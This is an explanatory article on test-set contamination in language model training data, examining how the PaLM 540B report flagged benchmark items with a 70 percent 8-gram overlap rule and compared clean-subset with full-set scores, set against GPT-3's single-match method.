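# The PaLM 540B contamination study: comparing scores on clean and full benchmarks

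## Why test questions in the training data are a problem, and what PaLM was

Researchers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, such as school arithmetic problems or questions about a short passage. A language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the public web, where the items of many benchmarks also appear. Contamination is the presence of test items, or parts of them, in a model's training text. Google's 2022 report on its language model PaLM included a check for contamination.

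Contamination makes a score ambiguous. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) ask in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* whether a better score means that the model has improved at the skill or that it has memorised the test. A model that solves 70 percent of the questions gets the same score as one that solves 50 percent and has memorised the answers to another 20 percent.

### How test items reach the training text

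Test questions can end up in training data without anyone cheating. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, a cleaned-up copy of one month's web crawl, for the test sets of well-known benchmarks. They describe two ways the questions get in. Some benchmarks are made from web text, such as IMDB film reviews, so the crawler collects the source pages. Others get onto the web when someone uploads the finished benchmark to a site like GitHub. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of internet text. They also traced leaked items to online quizzes and later benchmarks that reuse old questions, and to blog posts and papers that print a question as an example.

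The amount of test material in training data varies widely between benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus for training models, Xu and colleagues found close matches for 27.7 percent of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They also found matches for 40.1 percent of the passages they sampled from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the figure was 0.2 percent. PaLM did not train on DCLM-baseline, so these percentages don't apply to it, but they suggest that a single contamination figure for a model would mean very little.

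### Which part of the item leaks

The MMLU figure counts questions and the SQuAD figure counts passages, so the two are not quite comparable. A test item can leak into the training text as the passage alone, the question alone, or the question with its answer.

A leaked passage is the mildest case, since the model is given the passage during the test anyway, but it can be very common. In the QNLI benchmark, the model is given a question and a sentence from Wikipedia and has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6 percent of the test sentences in C4, but only 1.8 percent of the questions. An estimate of contamination can therefore depend heavily on which part of the test is searched for.

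When only the question leaks into the training data, the model has seen the wording and perhaps the options, but not the answer. For example, Xu and colleagues found a web page that prints a school science question about the best unit for the distance between the Milky Way and other galaxies, with its four options but no answer. When the answer leaks too, the model can simply recall it, and Dodge and colleagues regard such a test set as unsuitable for evaluating the model. Most close matches seem to include the answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort their matches in DCLM-baseline and found that 82.6 percent had the question and the correct answer together in the benchmark's own format, while 10.9 percent had the question without the answer.

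In most experiments, test items in the training data raise scores more when the answers are included. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained a small model, GPT-2-small, from scratch on three versions of the same corpus. Its SQuAD score, out of 100, was 9.1 with no test items added, 9.8 with their input text added, and 11.5 with the prompts and answers as well. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found a much larger difference in translation, where an item is a sentence plus its reference translation. They worked with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Adding both halves of the test items to the training text raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference.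 Adding either half alone had smaller and less consistent effects. One exception to the overall pattern is SST-2, which asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative. There, Jiang and colleagues got a larger gain from adding the text alone (48.3 to 54.9 percent) than from adding the text with its answers (51.0).

### Seeing an item and profiting from it

Recalling test answers seen in training can raise a score from practically zero to near the maximum. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models on corpora containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores hardly moved with up to about ten copies, but jumped to near the maximum at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically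 zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models. This showed that the gain came from recall, which was easy to establish because models this small (344 million parameters at most) cannot do competition mathematics. Recall is much harder to distinguish from ability in a large model that can solve some of the problems unaided.

Finding a test question in the training text does not prove that a model's score is too high, however, because the effect of exposure can fade with further training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training text between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 other questions out. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49.2 percent of the held-out questions and 64.8 percent of those that appeared four times in its training text. The advantage shrank as training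 continued on fresh text, and in a smaller model it eventually disappeared, even for questions repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a follow-up in which an effect of 144 repetitions was still detectable after a similar amount of further training, so the effect may not disappear completely.

### PaLM

Google announced PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, in April 2022 (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*). It had 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips, the largest TPU set-up used for training until then. Google also trained smaller versions, including one with 8 billion parameters. The training text came to 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Half of the text was social media conversations, 27 percent was filtered web pages, 13 percent was books, and the rest was code, Wikipedia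 and news (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*).

Benchmark scores were a large part of PaLM's announcement. Google tested PaLM on 29 widely used English benchmarks, and it beat earlier large models such as GPT-3 on 28 of them in the few-shot setting. In this setting, the model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training on the task. If leaked test questions had raised those scores, some of PaLM's lead might have come from recalling answers it had seen in training.

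Briakou and colleagues found that PaLM's training text contained more than 30 million translated sentence pairs across at least 44 languages, although nobody had put them there to teach translation. These pairs are not test items, but they show that a corpus of this size holds a lot of task material its makers never planned for, which gave reason to wonder whether it also held test questions.

The evidence on forgetting also suggests that PaLM may not have forgotten the test questions in its training data. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, the effect of contamination disappeared completely only when training continued for several times what they take as the standard ratio, about 20 training tokens per parameter. PaLM had roughly 1.4. The comparison is loose because the models in those experiments were hundreds of times smaller than PaLM.

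### Comparing the clean items with all of them

The easiest way to look for inflated scores is to sort the benchmark's questions after the model has finished training, usually by using n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, from "the cat sat" to "on the mat". A program searches the training text for each question's n-grams and flags the question if it finds enough of them. The PaLM report used 8-grams, and OpenAI had used a similar method for GPT-3 in 2020.

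The full set is every item in the benchmark, and the clean subset is the items that the rule did not flag. The clean-minus-full difference is the clean-subset score minus the full-set score. If leaks have inflated the full-set score, the model should do worse on the clean subset, and the difference should be negative.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, the rule flags 200. The model answers 180 of the flagged questions correctly (90 percent) and 560 of the 800 clean ones (70 percent). Its score on the full set is 740 out of 1,000, or 74 percent, so the clean-minus-full difference is 70 − 74 = −4 points. Singh and colleagues instead subtract the clean score from the full score and call the result the estimated performance gain, which here would be +4 points.

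Since the full set is a mixture of clean and flagged items, the difference can also be written as

clean − full = (share of items flagged) × (clean score − flagged score)

which in the example is 0.2 × (70 − 90) = −4. The formula is worth having because it shows how a large gap can hide. Had the rule flagged only 20 of the 1,000 questions, with the same scores of 90 and 70 percent, the difference would have been −0.4, which looks like nothing. For someone who wants to know how far the published score is off, that is the right answer, and Singh and colleagues prefer this measure partly because it takes the size of the flagged group into account. For someone who wants to know whether the model profits from leaked items when it has seen them, −0.4 is misleading.

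The comparison needs only the training text, the benchmark and the model's results on each item, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)*, Meta's report on a later family of models, uses the same method. The report estimates high gains from contamination on PiQA and HellaSwag, and virtually none on Natural Questions, although its rule flagged 52 percent of the Natural Questions items as contaminated.

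The comparison cannot establish a cause. In the invented example, the model may have done better on the 200 flagged questions because it had seen them or because they were easier, and either explanation would produce the same −4. Singh and colleagues say that analyses of this kind, including their own, are correlational.

### Testing the cause by retraining

To measure the effect of a leak, researchers have to train the model with and without the leaked items, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. Jiang and colleagues did this in the SQuAD experiment above, where adding the items and their answers raised the score from 9.1 to 11.5. They then tried the after-the-fact approach on the contaminated model, sorting the test items with an overlap rule from Meta's Llama 2 report. The scores showed no clear pattern. The items with the least overlap scored 9.9, those with the most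 scored 10.2, and the rest scored 11.4. Sorting did not reveal the effect that retraining had found, but it could hardly have worked here, because the researchers had put every test item into the corpus, including those the rule labelled clean.

Training models for these experiments is expensive. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for every number of copies, and say the expense kept their models small. Kocyigit and colleagues reached 8 billion parameters by training one clean model and branching each contaminated version off from a partly trained copy of it, which cut the computing they needed by more than half. *Train Once, Answer All* packs many experiments into a single training run for the same reason. *LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) avoids full training runs by fine-tuning existing models in pairs, so that for each test item one model saw the key fact and the other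 did not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, but the items are artificial and cannot be solved without the leaked fact, so these figures cannot be applied to an ordinary benchmark.

None of these experiments comes near PaLM's size. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and by that measure one run of PaLM takes about 160 times as much as the clean 8-billion-parameter model of Kocyigit and colleagues. To test whether the stray translations had made PaLM better at translating, Briakou and colleagues retrained versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but not the full model. Removing the translations lowered the 1-billion version's score by 7.4 BLEU points on average when it translated from major languages into English without examples. For the 8-billion version, the drop was about 2 or 3 points in several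 conditions. Because the effect changes this much between two small models, these results are a poor guide to what happens at 540 billion parameters.

The same problem applied to PaLM's benchmarks. The model was already trained, and a clean test of whether seeing the test items had raised its scores would have meant training it again without them. The study could still use the training text, the benchmarks and the finished model to learn about its scores.

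## How the PaLM report sorted benchmarks and flagged items

To check for contamination, the PaLM team first looked at how each benchmark was built and picked out ten whose items were likely to be in the training text. It then searched the training text for those items. This description of the study comes from later papers that report it.

### Choosing ten benchmarks

Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* that the PaLM team judged ten benchmarks to be at risk because of how they were built. Google tested PaLM on 29 English benchmarks, so the comparison of clean and full scores covers about a third of them. The other 19 have no clean subset, so the comparison provides no information about their scores.

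Singh and colleagues list the ten benchmarks. The table's last column marks five that Ravaut and colleagues describe as highly contaminated.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Heavily flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | |
| WebQuestions | Answer short factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine | |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage from a novel | |
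| ARC-easy | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | |
| ARC-challenge | Answer harder questions from the same collection | |
| Winograd | Work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to | Yes |
| WSC | Do the same task, in a version from the SuperGLUE test suite | Yes |
| CB | Decide whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | Yes |
| SQuADv2 | Answer a question from a Wikipedia passage, or recognise that the passage has no answer | Yes |
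| ReCoRD | Fill in the missing name in a sentence about a news article | Yes |

How a benchmark is built affects how it might leak into training data. The answer to a LAMBADA item is the next word of a novel, so a model that trained on the novel has also trained on the answer. A question that an annotator writes about an article is new text, so it reaches the web only if someone publishes it.

A benchmark wrongly judged to be safe at the first stage never gets to the second. The ten leave out PiQA, which tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. Meta later estimated high gains from contamination on both for Llama 3. There were already doubts about PiQA when PaLM came out. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), an earlier Google paper, put an asterisk on its own PiQA score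 because of overlap with the training text, and noted that OpenAI had done the same for GPT-3. A benchmark's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it was clean, though those models trained on other text, so their results don't prove that PaLM's PiQA score was too high.

### Why a passage from the web did not count

BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, is also missing from the list, and later papers give a reason. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model family before Llama 3, repeats the PaLM study's observation that some benchmarks, including BoolQ, take their passages word for word from the web, where they appear without the questions and answers. Such an item can match the training text almost completely and still give the model little unfair advantage.

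According to *BoolQ* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, each item has a question, a paragraph from a Wikipedia article, the article's title and the answer. The questions, such as "Is there such thing as a dominant eye?", come from Google searches. Annotators chose the paragraph and recorded whether the answer was yes or no. A model that trained on Wikipedia has probably seen the paragraph, but the Wikipedia page doesn't include the annotator's yes or no, which the model would need in order to cheat.

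*Latxa* (2024), a paper on a family of Basque language models, uses the same argument. The researchers checked twelve benchmarks against the models' training text, looking for matches as long as each benchmark's median text. One benchmark was a Basque version of QNLI, whose passages come from Wikipedia and whose median text was only five words long. They found matches for 71.0 percent of the QNLI items at least that long, while no other benchmark exceeded 7.1 percent at its own median length. They still treated QNLI as uncontaminated, citing the PaLM analysis, because they had not found the questions and answers alongside the passages.

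Some evidence supports the argument. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the DCLM-baseline corpus, reports heavy overlap between that corpus and both BoolQ and SQuAD. Yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus scored slightly higher on these two benchmarks when the researchers left out the items with the most overlap. If seeing the passages had helped much, the model should have scored lower without those items, unless they happened to be harder. The retraining experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the benefit may not be exactly zero, because adding only the text of SQuAD items raised a small model's score slightly.

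The argument works for BoolQ because the answer is a judgement about the passage, but it fails for tasks where the web text itself contains the answer. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* makes this point about ReCoRD, where the model has to choose the best way to complete a sentence. If the complete sentence was in the training text, the model may recall it. This would be a good reason to put ReCoRD and LAMBADA on the list of ten and leave BoolQ off it.

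The PaLM team's decision to split SQuADv2 is harder to explain, because the team did not split BoolQ, which has much the same design. Both pair a passage from the web with a question written by a person. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that crowd workers wrote SQuADv2's questions about Wikipedia articles, and that the dataset later gained more than 50,000 questions that the passage cannot answer. The later accounts don't explain why the team treated the two datasets differently. The team may have thought that copies of the whole SQuADv2 dataset, with its questions and answers, were on the web.

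If so, the exemption for BoolQ depends on the claim that its questions and answers were not in the training text. The way BoolQ was built makes this plausible but can't guarantee it, because anyone can upload a finished benchmark. The Latxa researchers made their exemption only after failing to find the questions and answers. The accounts of the PaLM study don't report whether its team ran the same check on each benchmark it left out.

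### The 70 percent rule

For the ten benchmarks on the list, the team flagged an item as contaminated if at least 70 percent of its 8-grams occurred at least once in the training text. *Llama 2*, Jiang and colleagues, Ravaut and colleagues and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) all describe the rule this way.

Ravaut and colleagues describe the 8-grams as runs of eight words. Singh and colleagues count tokens instead when they rebuild the rule for their own experiments, to keep it consistent with the other methods they test. Their overview table lists the run length as 13, but their main text uses eight, like the other accounts. The examples below use words.

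The number of 8-grams in an item of *w* words is *w* − 7, because the last one starts at word *w* − 7. An item of 27 words therefore has 20, and since 70% of 20 is 14, it is flagged if at least 14 of them match. If the matches come from a single copied stretch, that stretch must be at least 21 words long to contain that many 8-grams.

Each 8-gram only has to occur somewhere in the training text, however, so the 14 matches could in principle come from 14 unrelated web pages. An item can then look contaminated even though the model never saw it in one piece. The Llama 2 paper raises the same concern about overlap rules in general.

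An isolated match has little effect under this rule. If the training text contains just one run of eight words from the 27-word item, perhaps a stock phrase, that is one 8-gram out of 20, or 5 percent. Counting the share of *words* inside a match would give 8 out of 27, or 30 percent, for the same overlap. GPT-3's rule was much stricter, since a single match was enough to flag an item.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect, because every word in the middle of an item belongs to eight different 8-grams. If a web page reproduces the 27-word item with one word near the middle replaced, eight of the 20 8-grams no longer match. The remaining 12 make up 60 percent, and the rule counts the item as clean even though 26 of its 27 words are in the training text in the right order. Longer items survive such changes better:

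| Copy of the item in the training text | Shortest item that the rule still flags |
|---|---|
| One word replaced, away from the ends | 34 words |
| Two words replaced, well apart and away from the ends | 61 words |

Differences in capitalization and punctuation probably don't matter. The version that Singh and colleagues built converts all text to lower case and removes punctuation before it looks for matches.

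A question of seven words or fewer has no 8-grams, so the rule has nothing to count. Among PaLM's ten benchmarks, this affects WebQuestions most, since many of its questions are that short. The PaLM team may have handled short items differently, but the later accounts don't mention it. The Latxa paper avoids a fixed run length because its benchmarks vary so much, and in one of them the median question was four words long.

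Singh and colleagues report that the rule flagged between 20 and 85 percent of the items in each of the ten benchmarks as contaminated. The PaLM team then compared the model's scores on the clean subset and the full set of each benchmark.

### Which part of the item goes into the count

The rule that 70 percent of an item's 8-grams must match doesn't specify which text counts as part of the item. A SQuADv2 item has a passage, a question and an answer, and whether it is flagged can depend on which of these the program counts.

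The rule can flag an item even if its question has never been on the web. For example, an item might consist of a 150-word passage from a web page followed by a new 10-word question. Its 160 words form 153 8-grams. The 143 that lie wholly inside the passage all match, and the 10 that contain at least one word of the question don't. The overlap is 143 out of 153, or about 93 percent, so the rule flags the item. If the program counted only the question, it would find three 8-grams and no matches, and the item would be clean.

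It is more worrying if the question has leaked and the passage hasn't, especially if the answer leaked with the question. When the whole item is counted, only the question's three 8-grams match, which is 2 percent, so the item is classed as clean. A long passage therefore determines the label whether or not the question leaked. With a 10-word question, any fully copied passage of 31 words or more is enough to flag the item by itself.

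Counting passages can also leave very few clean items to compare. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, flagged more than 90 percent of the items in SQuADv2 and two other reading-comprehension benchmarks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, which followed GPT-3's method, only 106 of 11,873 SQuADv2 items were clean. For DROP, another reading benchmark, 61 of 9,536 were clean. The model scored 33.0 on those 61 and 22.4 on the full set, but 61 items are too few to conclude much from. PaLM's 70 percent threshold leaves more items clean than GPT-3's rule does, but it would still flag an item whose passage had been copied in full.

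The available accounts don't make clear which parts of each item PaLM's program counted. They refer to the 8-grams of a "sample" or a "data point", which could mean the question alone or the whole item. Jiang and colleagues write that studies such as PaLM's looked mainly at input text and tended to overlook answers. This doesn't show whether the program counted SQuADv2's passages, because that benchmark's input text includes both the passage and the question. Counting passages would explain why so many SQuADv2 items were flagged, since the passages come from Wikipedia, which was in PaLM's training text. Copies of the complete dataset in the training text would also explain it.

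Including the answer in the overlap check makes little difference when the answer is short. A 20-word trivia question has 13 8-grams, and adding a two-word answer brings the total to 15. If only the question has leaked, 13 of the 15 match, or 87 percent, and the rule flags the item as it would if the answer had leaked too. The clean-versus-full comparison therefore groups both kinds of leak together, although a leaked answer usually helps a model more.

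Multiple-choice items are more sensitive. Suppose that a 20-word science question has leaked without its four options, each of them six words long:

| Text that the program counts | Matching 8-grams | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 13 of 13 | 100% | Flagged |
| Question and correct option | 13 of 19 | 68% | Clean |
| Question and all four options | 13 of 37 | 35% | Clean |

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues checked the question together with the correct option. Xu and colleagues checked only the question in question-answering benchmarks and only the passage in reading tasks. The Llama 2 team matched the complete prompt, including its formatting, and said that earlier methods did not appear to consider formatting. Labels and instructions in a prompt add 8-grams that are unlikely to appear on ordinary web pages, so including them lowers the overlap a little further.

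A flagged item is easier to interpret in some of the ten benchmarks than in others. In TriviaQA and WebQuestions, where the model can be tested on the question alone, a flag on the question means that most of its wording appeared somewhere in the training text. In SQuADv2, a flag may mean only that PaLM had trained on the source Wikipedia article.

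## How GPT-3's method differed

PaLM's contamination check reworked one that OpenAI had published two years earlier for GPT-3. GPT-3's rule required far less overlap with the training data to flag an item, and OpenAI considered how each benchmark was built only after it had the scores.

### A filter with a bug

OpenAI first planned to remove the test items from the training text before training. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a program searched the text for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark. It deleted each run together with a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. It then discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters and any document split into more than ten pieces.

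An earlier version of the filter deleted a whole document after one match, so it could discard an entire book because a Wikipedia passage in a test set quoted a single line from it. The team also had the filter ignore runs of words that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

The filter had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books, and the team discovered this only when it checked for leftover overlap. Retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so the team instead tried to measure how much the overlap had affected the model's scores.

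OpenAI had done a similar analysis for its previous model, GPT-2, calculating what share of each benchmark's 8-grams occurred in the training text. Ravaut and colleagues report an average of 3.2 percent. GPT-3's training data was about a hundred times larger and included a lot of general web text, so the team expected more overlap.

### A single match is enough

For GPT-3, the number of consecutive words that counted as a match depended on the benchmark. The team set it to the 5th percentile of item length, so about 95 percent of the items were at least that long. For ordinary tasks, the minimum was eight words, because shorter runs produced too many accidental matches, and the maximum was 13, to keep the search fast. The run was nine words for Winograd, ten for TriviaQA and 13 for SQuADv2. Word puzzles such as anagrams needed much shorter runs, mostly of two words.

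The GPT-3 team called an item "dirty" if it shared one such run with any training document. The comparison ignored capitalization and punctuation.

Singh and colleagues describe GPT-3's rule differently when they rebuild it for their own experiments. They score each item by the share of its tokens that lie inside matching runs, and count the item as contaminated if its score exceeds a threshold. GPT-3's appendix includes no such score. The two versions agree only if the threshold is zero, so that any match is enough.

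The team made the rule even more cautious by searching its whole text collection, although GPT-3 trained on only 40 percent of the web-crawl part. Some flagged items may therefore match pages GPT-3 never trained on.

A rule that needs only one match also flags items that merely contain a stock phrase. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning problems, flagged a problem if a single run of eight tokens also occurred in the training data. This flagged three of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, and all three matches were common mathematical wording such as "find the value of x such that". Removing the three problems changed the score only from 81.2 to 81.0. GPT-3's rule flagged far more. The results table has 42 rows, one for each benchmark or version of a benchmark, and in nine of them more than half of the items were dirty.

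### What the team found in the dirty items

The OpenAI team took a clean score more than 1 or 2 percent below the full score as a possible sign of inflation. Most benchmarks barely moved. The team looked more closely at those where the clean score fell noticeably, and at those with so many dirty items that the comparison was unreliable. These are some of the results, from the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*:

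| Benchmark | Dirty items | Full-set score | Clean-subset score | Clean minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | +9.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 94% | 69.8 | 68.4 | −1.4 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | −7.0 |
| Winograd | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 | −2.4 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | −3.0 |
| German-to-English translation | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 | −2.2 |

The first three are reading-comprehension benchmarks. DROP has the most alarming number in the table, an apparent seven-point gain in GPT-3's score from leaked items. The team thought it more likely that the gap arose because the few remaining clean items were of a slightly different kind from the rest. When it inspected the matches, it found that the training documents contained only the source passages, without the questions or answers, so GPT-3 had no answers to recall.

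QuAC supports this reading. Only 38 of its 7,353 items were clean, and GPT-3 scored almost ten points higher on them, which leaked answers can't explain. On DROP, the model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* did better on the clean items, the opposite of GPT-3's result. When a rule flags more than 90 percent of a benchmark, the difference seems to depend mostly on which few items happen to be left.

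The translation result was also a false alarm. None of the dirty items the team inspected had a sentence and its translation together in the training text. The matches were in one language only, mostly snippets about events in the news.

In the word puzzles, the rule flagged easy items. One puzzle asks the model to reverse a word, and many of the flagged items were palindromes such as "kayak", where the answer is the same as the question. Removing them made the test harder, so the score fell. In one of the anagram tasks, GPT-3 solved 49.8 percent of the dirty items and 13.8 percent of the clean ones, but only 3 percent of the items were dirty, so the clean score was just 1.2 points below the full score.

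On PIQA, GPT-3 answered 89.9 percent of the dirty items correctly and 79.3 percent of the clean ones. The test set came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-3's training text, and the test answers were not public, so GPT-3 could not have trained on the finished benchmark. But the crowd workers who wrote the items had used web pages, and some of those pages were in the training text. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean items. OpenAI's team therefore suspected that the items workers had copied from web pages were easier. The team couldn't prove this, so it put an asterisk next to GPT-3's PIQA score.

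Winograd also got an asterisk, for a better reason. Although the drop in score was small, the team found 132 of the benchmark's problems in the training text, in a different format from the one used in the test. The paper's main text puts the share of dirty items at 45 percent, while the appendix lists 164 of 273, or 60 percent.

LAMBADA's contamination was also real, but it hardly affected the score. The items come from novels, so they may have been among the text that the filter missed because of its bug. The paper notes that the team's fill-in-the-blank format rules out the simplest kind of recall, where the model continues a passage it has seen. However, the team also tested GPT-3 without the blanks, and the clean score was still only 0.6 points lower than the full score.

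Four tests of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text, along with the Children's Book Test, were almost entirely in the training data. The team had no usable clean subset to compare with the full benchmarks, so it left these results out of the paper.

GPT-3's rule produced a long list of possible cases of contamination, and the team then read samples of the matches to decide which ones mattered. This makes the study stronger than the rule alone would suggest, but its conclusions depend on judgement calls that readers can't easily check.

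### The two methods side by side

| | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit matched | A run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark (shorter for word puzzles) | A run of 8 words |
| Matching required | One run | At least 70% of the item's runs |
| Use of benchmark construction | Afterwards, to interpret the dirty items | Beforehand, to choose which benchmarks to split |
| Benchmarks compared | 42, counting different versions separately | 10 |
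| Main risk | False positives: harmless items that the rule flags | False negatives: contaminated items that the rule misses |

PaLM's team departed from Google's earlier practice. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a model announced a few months before PaLM, used GPT-3's rule, which flagged so many items in BoolQ that only 7.86 percent were clean. PaLM's team avoided this problem by setting BoolQ aside before splitting any benchmarks.

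All ten of PaLM's benchmarks also appear in GPT-3's results. PaLM's rule flagged between 20 and 85 percent of each one. One would expect GPT-3's rule to flag more, and it did for SQuADv2, at 94 percent. But it flagged less of others, including only 3 percent of ARC-challenge, 4 percent of ARC-easy and 7 percent of CB.

The likely reason is that the two models trained on different text. The GLaM results show how much this matters, because the rule was essentially the same as GPT-3's and several of the test sets were the same size:

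| Benchmark | Dirty items, GPT-3 | Dirty items, GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60% | 92% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 8% | 55% |
| ANLI, first round (a harder version of the same task) | 20% | 96% |

GLaM's training text came from a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens. OpenAI's filter, despite its bug, had also removed some of the overlap from GPT-3's training text. The share of a benchmark that gets flagged therefore depends on the training text as much as on the rule, and only a test on the same text can show which rule is stricter.

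Jiang and colleagues compared contamination rules on the same data, although they used them to flag training documents rather than test items. They looked for training documents that overlapped with a benchmark of news articles. A rule that required only one shared run of nine words flagged 3.48 percent of the documents, while PaLM's rule, which requires 70 percent of the 8-grams in a sentence to match, flagged 0.03 percent. They left PaLM's rule out of their retraining experiments because it would have removed so few documents.

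### The same 27 words under both rules

Suppose a benchmark item has 27 words and GPT-3's run length for this benchmark is 13. A web page in the training text contains 13 of those words in a row and nothing else from the item. Under GPT-3's rule, this one match is enough to flag the item.

Under PaLM's rule, the same run of 13 words contains 13 − 7 = 6 matching 8-grams. The whole item has 20, so 30 percent of its 8-grams match and it counts as clean.

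The two rules move further apart as items get longer, because GPT-3's requirement stays at 13 words while PaLM's grows with the item:

| Length of the item | Copied run that GPT-3's rule needs | Copied run that PaLM's rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 13 words | 13 words |
| 27 words | 13 words | 21 words |
| 60 words | 13 words | 45 words |
| 160 words | 13 words | 115 words |

GPT-3's rule can flag a 160-word item as contaminated because of a single quoted sentence. That sentence might help the model if it is the question itself, but not if it is background the model doesn't need.

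PaLM's rule can also flag an item that is clean under GPT-3's rule. Suppose that three unrelated web pages each share 12 words in a row with the 27-word item: the first has words 1 to 12, the second words 6 to 17, and the third words 11 to 22. No page shares 13 words in a row with the item, so it is clean under GPT-3's rule. But each run contains five 8-grams, and the runs have no 8-grams in common. Fifteen of the item's twenty 8-grams, or 75 percent, therefore occur in the training text, so PaLM's rule flags the item.

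When GPT-3's run length is 13 and only PaLM's rule flags an item of at least 15 words, the matches must come from separate passages. They can't come from a single copy with a few words changed, because enough changes to break up every run of 13 words would also leave fewer than 70 percent of the item's 8-grams intact. Matches from separate passages are most likely with formulaic text, where many pages use similar wording.

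In benchmarks where GPT-3 used runs of eight words (8-grams), such as WebQuestions, GPT-3's rule flags every item that PaLM's rule flags. Each of those items has at least one matching 8-gram, which is enough for GPT-3's rule to flag it.

The Llama 2 team tried to deal with scattered matches by repeating its analysis with longer minimum runs, from 10 to 50 tokens. A long run is much less likely to occur in the training text by accident, but a high minimum also makes the analysis more likely to miss leaked text that someone has edited.

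### Which mistakes matter more

OpenAI wanted a clean subset it could trust, and *Llama 2* describes the single-match rule as deliberately conservative for this reason. If the rule flags every item that might have leaked, the remaining items should show how well the model does without help from leaked data.

A hypothetical benchmark shows why this aim is sensible. It has 1,000 equally difficult questions, 100 of which have leaked. The model answers 90 percent of the leaked questions correctly and 70 percent of the others, so its full score is 72 percent, two points higher than it would be without the leak. A cautious rule flags all 100 leaked questions but also 500 that have not leaked, while a selective rule flags 50 of the leaked questions and no others.

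| | Cautious rule | Selective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean items | 400 | 950 |
| Clean score | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Clean minus full | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Score on flagged items | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Typical chance variation in clean minus full | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |

The cautious rule gives the correct inflation even though most of the questions it flags are harmless. The selective rule gives less than half of the correct figure, because the 50 leaked questions it missed are still in the clean subset and raise the clean score.

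The cautious rule removes so many questions that chance alone could easily hide a two-point effect or double it. It also works only if the clean and flagged questions are equally difficult, which the OpenAI team warned might not be true of its own benchmarks.

PaLM's 70 percent threshold instead helps ensure that the flagged items are contaminated. In the example, the selective rule clearly shows that the model benefits from leaked questions, since it scores 90 percent on the flagged questions and 71 percent on the rest. The cautious rule almost hides this benefit because its flagged group includes harmless questions, which lower the group's score to 73 percent.

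PaLM's team nevertheless compared the clean subset with the full set, which is the comparison that missed leaks distort most. A rule designed to avoid false positives suits it poorly. How much this matters in practice depends on how many leaked items the rule misses, which can't be determined from the invented numbers.

*Llama 2* judges PaLM's method to be an improvement on GPT-3's. It criticizes the older method because the single-match rule doesn't measure how much of an item is contaminated, and because the method ignores how people construct benchmarks. PaLM's method addresses the first problem by measuring the share of an item that matches, so a stock phrase in a long item no longer counts as contamination. It addresses the second by dealing with copied passages like BoolQ's before the comparison starts. The second criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose team did consider how benchmarks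 are constructed when it inspected the matches.

PaLM's method gives less confidence that items labeled "clean" are uncontaminated. If a web page contains 20 consecutive words of the 27-word example item, 13 of the item's 20 8-grams match. That is 65 percent, so the item goes into the clean subset, though GPT-3's rule would have flagged it.

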